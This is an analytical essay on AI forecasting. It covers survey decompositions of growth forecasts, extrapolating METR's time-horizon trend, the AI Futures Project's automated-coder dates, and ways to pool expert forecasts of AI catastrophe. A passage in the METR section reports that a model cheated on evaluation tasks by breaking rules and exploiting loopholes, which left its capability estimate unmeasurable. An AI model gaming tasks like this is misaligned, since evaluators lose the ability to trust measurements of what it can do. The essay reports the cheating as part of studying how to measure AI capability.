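The surveyed economists also disagree with Epoch's model about economics. Cunningham cites one version of the model in which the world economy grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The median economist expects US growth of 3.3 percent in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks. The gap could arise because firms take time to adopt new technology, so AI able to do a task may not be doing it yet. Cunningham counts the speed of adoption as an economic question, so by his definition this would still be a disagreement about economics.

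The economists may not have pictured the rapid scenario in full, though. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that things "would go bananas". A respondent who finds rapid progress far-fetched may similarly imagine a milder version of it. If some respondents do this and others don't, their disagreement about AI will show up as disagreement about growth within the scenario.

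Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited. The rationales suggest that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. That is some reassurance that disagreement within the scenario doesn't mainly come from respondents imagining different versions of it. However, if many respondents assumed weaker robots than the scenario describes, they would also have forecast less growth, making the gap between scenarios too small. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it.

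A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on the decomposition also supports Karger and colleagues. They split the economists by whether they gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability. The group that gave it a higher probability predicted only slightly higher growth, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Among these economists, views of AI progress were therefore a poor predictor of GDP forecasts.

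The argument with Cunningham is partly about whose disagreement needs explaining. Suppose Ada gives rapid progress a 60 percent chance and expects it to bring growth of 18 percent, while Ben gives it 5 percent and expects growth of 3. Both expect 2 percent otherwise. Ada's overall forecast is 11.6 percent and Ben's is 2.05. We can see what would happen if Ben adopted Ada's views:

| Ben adopts | Ben's growth forecast |
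|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.05% |
| Ada's probability of rapid progress | 2.6% |
| Ada's view of its effect on growth | 2.8% |
| Both | 11.6% |

Persuading Ben about AI alone, or about economics alone, would barely change his forecast. Nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts closes only when he changes his mind about both, because the effect of each belief depends on the other. There is therefore no clear answer to whether a pair like this disagrees about AI or about economics. The four-part decomposition would still produce an answer, with about three times as much disagreement about the scenario as within the scenarios, because it measures the gap mainly by the views of people who think rapid progress is likely.

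Most of the survey's economists are like Ben. Cunningham's table includes estimates like Ada's, so it isn't surprising that he found AI progress to matter more.

### Answers that did not fit the curves

Respondents didn't forecast growth in the merged scenario, and they gave only three points (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) for their unconditional and rapid forecasts. The researchers fitted a normal curve to each set of three points, then inferred the merged scenario's growth distribution by requiring each person's answers to be consistent. For some people the result was a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped those answers.

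Karger and colleagues dropped 7 percent of economists' answers and 22 percent of AI experts' answers about growth in 2030, and 30 percent of AI experts' answers about unemployment in 2050. They note that these answers may have failed because of the fitted curves rather than because the respondents contradicted themselves.

Their own example shows how this can happen. If B reported his unconditional forecast correctly, his three percentiles would be 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1 percent. A normal curve fitted to them by least squares has a variance of about 0.92. But the gap between B's scenario means alone contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.6² = 1.17, which leaves nothing for his uncertainty within the scenarios. With this fit, the method would discard B's answers even though they are consistent, and it would discard A's too. The normal curve has one peak and thin tails, so it misses much of the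 variance that comes from a second peak far to the right.

Someone who expects rapid AI to change growth only slightly has a forecast with a single peak, which avoids this problem. The procedure may therefore tend to remove people who expect a large effect, which would make the variance between scenarios look too small. If, for example, the discarded 22 percent expected a gap of six points and everyone else a gap of one, the average gap would be 2.1 points, and about 20 percent of the variance would lie between the scenarios. That is four times the published share but much less than half, and including these people would also increase the disagreement within the rapid scenario.

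The researchers also capped growth rates at 10 percent in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. In the rapid-progress scenario, a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for the late 2040s. Because the cap makes forecasts of 10 and 25 percent identical, it shrinks the gap between scenarios and hides disagreement about how large the effect would be.

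Merging slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI, since the economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, but the effect on growth forecasts is small. The variance between scenarios, calculated from the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts, is about 5 percent of the total with two scenarios and 8.5 percent with three. An economist who moves 40 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers her growth forecast by only 0.24 points, because the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are 0.6 points apart.

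None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the conclusion about economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. The result for AI experts is less certain, because more of their answers were lost and more of these experts expect growth above the limit.

### A second panel with higher odds of rapid progress

In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the same survey. They thought rapid progress was more likely, but their growth forecasts were much the same. The table gives each group's medians, with this survey's figure first and LEAP's second:

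| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2030 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% / 20% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.3% / 3.0% |
| AI experts | 15% / 23% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% / 15% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 3.5% |
| Public | 19% / 20% | 2.4% / 2.5% | 3.5% / 3.8% |

The two panels recruited different people, which may explain the higher odds. LEAP's wave also ran from 9 February to 2 March, while some respondents to the longer survey had answered as early as October. Karger and colleagues treat the comparison as early evidence that people have come to expect faster progress.

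The higher odds make little difference to the decomposition. If growth is one percentage point higher under rapid progress, raising the chance of that scenario from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.1 points to expected growth. At 20 percent, the variance between scenarios is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16, or about 7 percent of the total variance.

A larger expected effect on growth would increase the share of the variance that lies between the scenarios. In LEAP's wave of June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters associated rapid progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies. If that means growth of 4 percent instead of 2, and rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, about 23 percent of the variance would lie between the scenarios.

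We may not be able to tell by 2030 which gap is right. Only one scenario will happen, and a forecast of growth with rapid progress can be scored only if progress is rapid, which the average economist gives a 14 percent chance. Even then, there will be only one five-year growth average to compare with the forecasts. The economists' pooled forecast for growth with rapid progress has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so growth of 4 percent would be unsurprising whether they had expected 3 percent or 5 percent.

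## METR's time horizon: turning a trend into a date

A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a milestone by taking a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily and extending the trend until it passes the milestone's threshold. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person.

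### What the horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR gives each model a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which we can write as

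ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50 percent horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope b measures how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. When p is 80 percent, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If b is 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 1.6 hours.

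*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the gap. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. A model that completes 8-hour tasks half the time would then complete tasks of about 2.6 hours 80 percent of the time.

An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 8 hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do an employee's daily work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and that software can score most of the results automatically. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third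 of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the possible faster rate as one doubling every four months.

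### The crossing date

The crossing date is the date on which a rising measure first passes a threshold. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, it will be h₀ × 2^(w/d) after w months. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for the wait gives

w = d × log₂(T / h₀)

The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when a model would reach an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching 8 hours required a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings. If the record doubles every four months, a model would reach 8 hours in about 10 months, in February 2027. Doubling every seven months would take about 17 months and move the date to September 2027.

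The median expert's answer was 2030. The horizon would get there that late only if it doubled as slowly as once every 18 to 23 months, depending on whether the expert meant the start or the end of the year. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

The panel also forecast the highest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Putting the two answers into the formula gives one doubling time for the rest of 2026 and another for the years after it:

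| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Year of 8 hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

For the months just ahead, all three groups' forecasts roughly followed METR's long-run trend and barely differed. Their dates for reaching an 8-hour time horizon are nine years apart because they disagree about how much the trend will slow afterwards. The experts' medians imply that it would slow at least fourfold from January 2027.

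The near-term forecasts looked too low even before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to what the experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year. Even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, the record would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December, twice the experts' forecast.

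METR's record time horizon doubled in 18 days, faster than the technology itself improved. METR often publishes a result well after it starts measuring, so the record in April was partly out of date. A forecast of the record therefore depends on when METR publishes its results as well as on how quickly AI improves.

### How distance spreads the dates

Suppose Ada expects a doubling every four months and Ben expects one every seven. They will agree fairly closely about a threshold that is near and differ by years about one that is far away. *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on the software business, projects METR's trend to a skilled person's workday, week, month and year. Starting from the 1.5 hours of April 2026, Ada's and Ben's waits for the same four thresholds are:

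| Threshold | Doublings to go | Ada's wait | Ben's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.4 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 40 hours | 4.7 | 19 months | 33 months |
| 167 hours | 6.8 | 27 months | 48 months |
| 2,000 hours | 10.4 | 42 months | 73 months |

The gap grows from 7 months to 31, although Ada and Ben disagree about the rate by the same amount in every row. The gap equals the number of doublings multiplied by the difference between their doubling times, while the ratio of their waits stays at 7 to 4. Comparing the spreads of dates for two milestones is therefore misleading unless the milestones are about equally far away.

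An error in the current measured horizon, by contrast, shifts every crossing date by the same amount, however distant the threshold. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, each date comes one doubling time earlier. The measurement therefore matters a great deal for near thresholds, but the growth rate matters more as thresholds get further away.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) gives a range for each crossing date by refitting the trend to 10,000 random resamples of the models. The range reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from METR's choice of tasks. The paper describes its dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

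### Reasons to expect a later date

The simplest reason is that the fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and can't keep doing so once this takes up a sizable share of their computing budget. But even if the doubling time returned to seven months, the record would still reach 8 hours in 2027.

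Longer tasks may also be harder in a way that the trend doesn't capture. The formula treats a step from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds the first step much easier. If so, extrapolating from the early part of the trend makes later progress look easier than it will be. However, the leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, and their progress showed little sign of slowing over the next year.

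An expert can also give a late median without expecting slow, steady growth. Suppose she sees a 45 percent chance that the trend continues and the record comes in 2027, and a 55 percent chance that progress stalls and the record comes after 2031. Her median is later than 2031, even though 2027 is the most likely single year. Government restrictions or a deliberate pause by the companies could be among the reasons she expects a stall.

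These reasons are all reasonable, but the panel's record on programming suggests another, which is that people find it hard to believe an exponential trend even when they know about it. Specialists have this difficulty too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, discusses forecasts for 2026 that the writer made when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after making the forecasts, the writer considered the ones for software engineering much too conservative.

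### When the tasks run out

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Without enough tasks that the model fails, METR can't set a reliable upper limit on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so this result alone couldn't show whether progress had sped up.

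In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

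Cheating became a second problem in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating, meaning breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Excluding them also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

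A scoring rule alone accounts for the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster pace.

Suppose someone had asked in January whether any model released by the end of June would have a 50 percent horizon of at least 48 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer is no under METR's standard rule and yes under the other two. If the question requires a number that METR considers reliable, this model can't settle it. A usable resolution criterion therefore has to specify the version of the task set, the treatment of cheating, and what happens if METR publishes no reliable value. It should also say whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach the threshold, and whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to METR's publication.

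METR published a larger update on 20 November. For it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

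New tasks make high values more reliable, but they complicate older forecasts. The panel forecast the horizon in April and May, when the record came from the old task set. If the new set gives the same model a different value, the panel was predicting a quantity that METR has since redefined.

### The benchmark and the job

Critics of the horizon argue that real work is much harder than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles far shorter tasks there than projected. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

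OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

We put these rates into METR's formula, assuming that every task in a group has the group's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Both sides can therefore find support in the same data, depending on the success rate they choose.

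The 80 percent figures are very rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents different kinds of work in October than in March. But the calculation suggests why the choice of success rate matters so much for a milestone. The agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, which raises the 50 percent horizon, but they did not become reliable at short tasks.

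### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, builds models that combine trends like METR's with assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. One of the group's main milestones is the automated coder, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

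The group has moved its dates a long way, both earlier and later. In December 2025 its new model put the automated coder at May 2031, about four years later than before, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色. He attributes the later date to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the new model represents in more detail.

That model used METR's horizon to set the date of the automated coder, which requires assumptions about how long a task the coder must be able to complete and whether the doublings will get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings would then approach 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite within that time. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach 8 hours in 9 months, compared with 10 months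 if every doubling took four months. It would reach 2,000 hours in 27 months instead of 42. People who agree about all the data so far can therefore still disagree widely about when the horizon will reach a distant threshold.

In mid-2026 the group gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that the uplift was 2, that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. The uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the upper figure from an earlier METR study, the wait would be 33 months. An uplift threshold is easier to justify than a threshold in hours, but the present uplift is harder to measure than the present time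 horizon.

Kokotajlo's colleagues used the same model with their own estimates and then adjusted the results. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because calculations based on uplift, the horizon and AI companies' revenue all gave nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had guessed the inputs for all three calculations himself and the group acknowledged that it might have been biased towards its existing views.

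Then, on 5 November, METR published its findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises them, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that all the group's forecasters now expect this system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. (It is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, so the date can't be compared directly with May 2031.)

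Doubling the speed of progress does not by itself explain Lifland's change. If his earlier date meant mid-2030, it was about 3.6 years away in November 2026. Progress at twice the expected speed would cut that to 1.8 years, giving a date in the autumn of 2028. Even three times the speed, the top of METR's range, would give January 2028. A forecast of 2027 requires expecting a further speed-up or having other evidence as well.

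The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Zvi thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been telling them for months.

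The group's forecasts for this milestone are now closer together, and the forecasters name the same report as their largest influence. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, all of their dates are likely to be too early. They still disagree about the next step, AI that can automate all white-collar work, and their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

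Forecasts for a single year can be scored much sooner. The group and the website AI Digest ran a public survey about AI progress in 2025, with questions on benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and public attention to AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecast, the median of the participants' medians, was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

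The survey's 413 ranked forecasters were mostly people who expected fast progress. Their median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about right, which the AI Futures Project suggests would "naively" put such AI on track for 2030. But participants who expected it after 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it sooner, so the benchmark results don't favour the earlier dates. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views of long-term risk.

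Three of the group's own staff did well, finishing 10th, 16th and 41st. They were better than most at forecasting public attention and progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which AI improved faster than the pooled forecast. Of the three, Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

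The AI Futures Project didn't report whether the questions that divided forecasters most also produced the largest errors, and apparently nobody else has tested this with the survey's data. It would be easy to test by measuring the spread of the forecasts and the error of the pooled forecast for each question, both as ratios so that dollars and benchmark scores are comparable, and then checking whether the two measures rank the questions in the same order. But a survey has few questions. With ten, for example, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The 2026 survey, which closed to new forecasts on 25 January, will add a second year of outcomes.

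## Forecasts of AI catastrophe: is disagreement itself a warning?

Most of the forecasts so far concern what AI will be able to do. In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how much harm it will cause. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage). The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

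Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts here, although in the 2022 tournament their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was an eighth of the AI experts'.

The panel also forecast a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
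|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the gap between 2 and 10 percent reflects how much more dangerous they think AI would be if it developed quickly, not disagreement among them. In their rationales, both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, since some expected smaller disasters to push governments into imposing safeguards first.

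In February, the panel's AI experts had given rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is at least about 4 percent. (This is rough, because it combines medians from two waves.)

As in the AI Impacts survey, a median can also hide a large minority with very different views.

### Catastrophes of different sizes

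*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks far more alarming than the panel's survey, which was published in the same month. It used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who, according to MIT Sloan, specialise in assessing AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that these experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5 percent. The experts put all 24 risks above 5 percent even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions.

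LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe only a 1 percent chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. But the Delphi study counts any event that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or has "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". LEAP used the same $100 billion threshold for its smaller harm event, which its experts gave a one-in-four chance by 2031. Their median date for that event, 2035, assumes that it happens by 2050. If the one-in-four figure does too, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16 percent. Both figures are close to the Delphi study's 21.5 percent.

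The definitions don't explain everything, though, and the Delphi experts may well also be more worried than LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent, far above anything LEAP's experts forecast. This figure is too high because the risks in the study overlap heavily.

Wording also matters within a single survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

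Each respondent also got one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The first asked for the chance that future AI advances cause this, and 47 percent of those asked gave at least 10 percent. The second asked for the chance that it happens because humans can't control advanced AI systems, and 51 percent gave at least 10 percent. On the third, a variant of the first, 41 percent did.

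The second question describes only some of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the first's. The four-point difference could be chance, given groups of 1,321 and 661 people, but the ten-point difference between the second and third questions is too large to be chance. Perhaps a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The wording effect can be very large for people with less technical training. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events.

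Some researchers reject the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in an existential risk. If many other sceptics declined too, the survey's averages are too high. Such refusals probably weren't common, because 95 percent of the respondents finished the survey and only about 10 percent said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

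A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". This result can be reconciled with the AI Impacts survey, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still name false information when asked about her worries. Among AI Impacts' own respondents, 86 percent called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed.

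### The aeroplane argument

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, compares disagreement among AI experts to disagreement about whether your aeroplane will explode. If 30 percent of experts say it will and 70 percent say it won't, you should act as if there is a significant risk, rather than do nothing because the experts haven't reached a consensus. The article makes this point about how soon AGI might arrive, but it applies at least as naturally to catastrophe.

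The argument is strongest against people who are confident that no catastrophe will happen. Suppose Ben gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and learns that equally qualified colleagues give it 30 percent. If he thinks there is even a 5 percent chance they are right, his estimate should rise to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 30, or about 1.6 percent, which is sixteen times his original estimate. If one of the colleagues gives Ben's view the same 5 percent weight, her estimate falls only from 30 to 28.5 percent. Disagreement therefore changes a very low estimate proportionally much more than a moderate one, and anyone who keeps the low estimate must be almost certain the others are wrong.

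This is a good reason not to be complacent, but Ben's estimate rises because his colleagues' estimates are high. If he had been the only one at 0.1 percent and everyone else had agreed on 30 percent, he would have had more reason to worry, even though the experts would have disagreed less.

### The same average, the same risk

Suppose five forecasters on one panel each give a catastrophe a 20 percent chance. On a second panel, four give it 5 percent and one gives it 80 percent. Both panels average 20 percent.

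As with Ada and Ben's milestone forecasts, the total variance depends only on the average probability p. It is p(1 − p), or 0.16 for both panels. On the first panel, all of it is individual uncertainty, while on the second, disagreement accounts for (4 × 0.15² + 0.6²)/5 = 0.09 of it. Anyone who uses a linear pool should therefore assign a catastrophe the same probability in both cases, regardless of how widely the forecasts spread around the average.

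The same is true of the aeroplane. If 30 percent of the experts are certain that it will explode and the rest are certain that it won't, the linear pool gives a 30 percent chance of an explosion. If every expert gave a 30 percent chance, they would all agree, but nobody should board in that case either.

Disagreement guarantees some individual error. As with growth forecasts, the members' average squared error exceeds that of their pooled forecast by exactly the variance of their forecasts, which is 0.09 on the second panel. If no catastrophe happens, the pool's Brier score is 0.04 and the members average 0.13. If one does, the scores are 0.64 and 0.73. So a wide spread proves that some forecasters are wrong or badly informed, but not whether they are the worried ones or the calm ones.

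An aeroplane passenger may have another reason for alarm when engineers disagree, because engineers nearly always agree that an airliner is safe. Suppose they disagree about 90 percent of dangerous aeroplanes and 5 percent of safe ones. Disagreement then multiplies the odds of danger by 18, which would raise a 1 percent risk to about 15 percent. But if experts disagree about 90 percent of dangerous new technologies and 80 percent of harmless ones, disagreement multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and a 1 percent risk becomes about 1.1 percent.

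AI seems closer to the second case, because AI experts disagree about nearly everything, including when machines could replace retail salespeople. But the percentages are invented, and estimating real ones would require a record of how much experts disagreed about many earlier technologies before anyone knew which were dangerous.

### Three ways to pool three forecasts

All this depends on the linear pool, and other pooling rules give very different answers. If three forecasters give 0.1, 1 and 30 percent, their average is 10.4 percent, their median is 1 percent and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.6 percent. A change in one person's answer affects the rules differently:

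| Forecasts | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20.4% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |

The linear pool is the right choice if one of the three has the correct model and we have no idea which. Unlike the other two rules, it also guarantees that the pooled chances of a first catastrophe before 2050 and between 2050 and 2100 add up to the pooled chance for the whole period. But the most worried person largely determines the result.

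The median protects against that, and against people who misread the question or exaggerate to get attention. But it leaves out a minority's view altogether. If 30 percent of engineers are certain that the aeroplane will explode, the median forecast is that it won't. Anyone persuaded by the aeroplane argument should therefore be uneasy about surveys that report only medians.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether we pool forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so everyone's odds should rise tenfold. This mean then rises from 1.6 to 14 percent in either order. The linear pool gives 30 percent if we update first and 54 percent if we average first. The results differ because the forecaster at 30 percent had considered the warning sign more likely than the others did, and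 so should get more weight once it appears. Averaging with equal weights after the update ignores this.

But the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. In the table's last row, moving one forecaster from 0.1 to 0.0001 percent cuts the result to a tenth of its previous value. One sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did finish at 0.0001 percent. The experiment with college graduates suggests that such small estimates also depend most on how the question is worded. For catastrophes, then, the geometric mean gives the most influence to the least reliable estimates. The linear pool seems safer unless the forecasters have good evidence for probabilities that small.

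Some analysts also extremize the pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from the starting point. They reason that forecasters with different evidence should become more confident when they combine it. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that raises her probability to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. All three pooling rules give 70 percent, but someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds and get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent.

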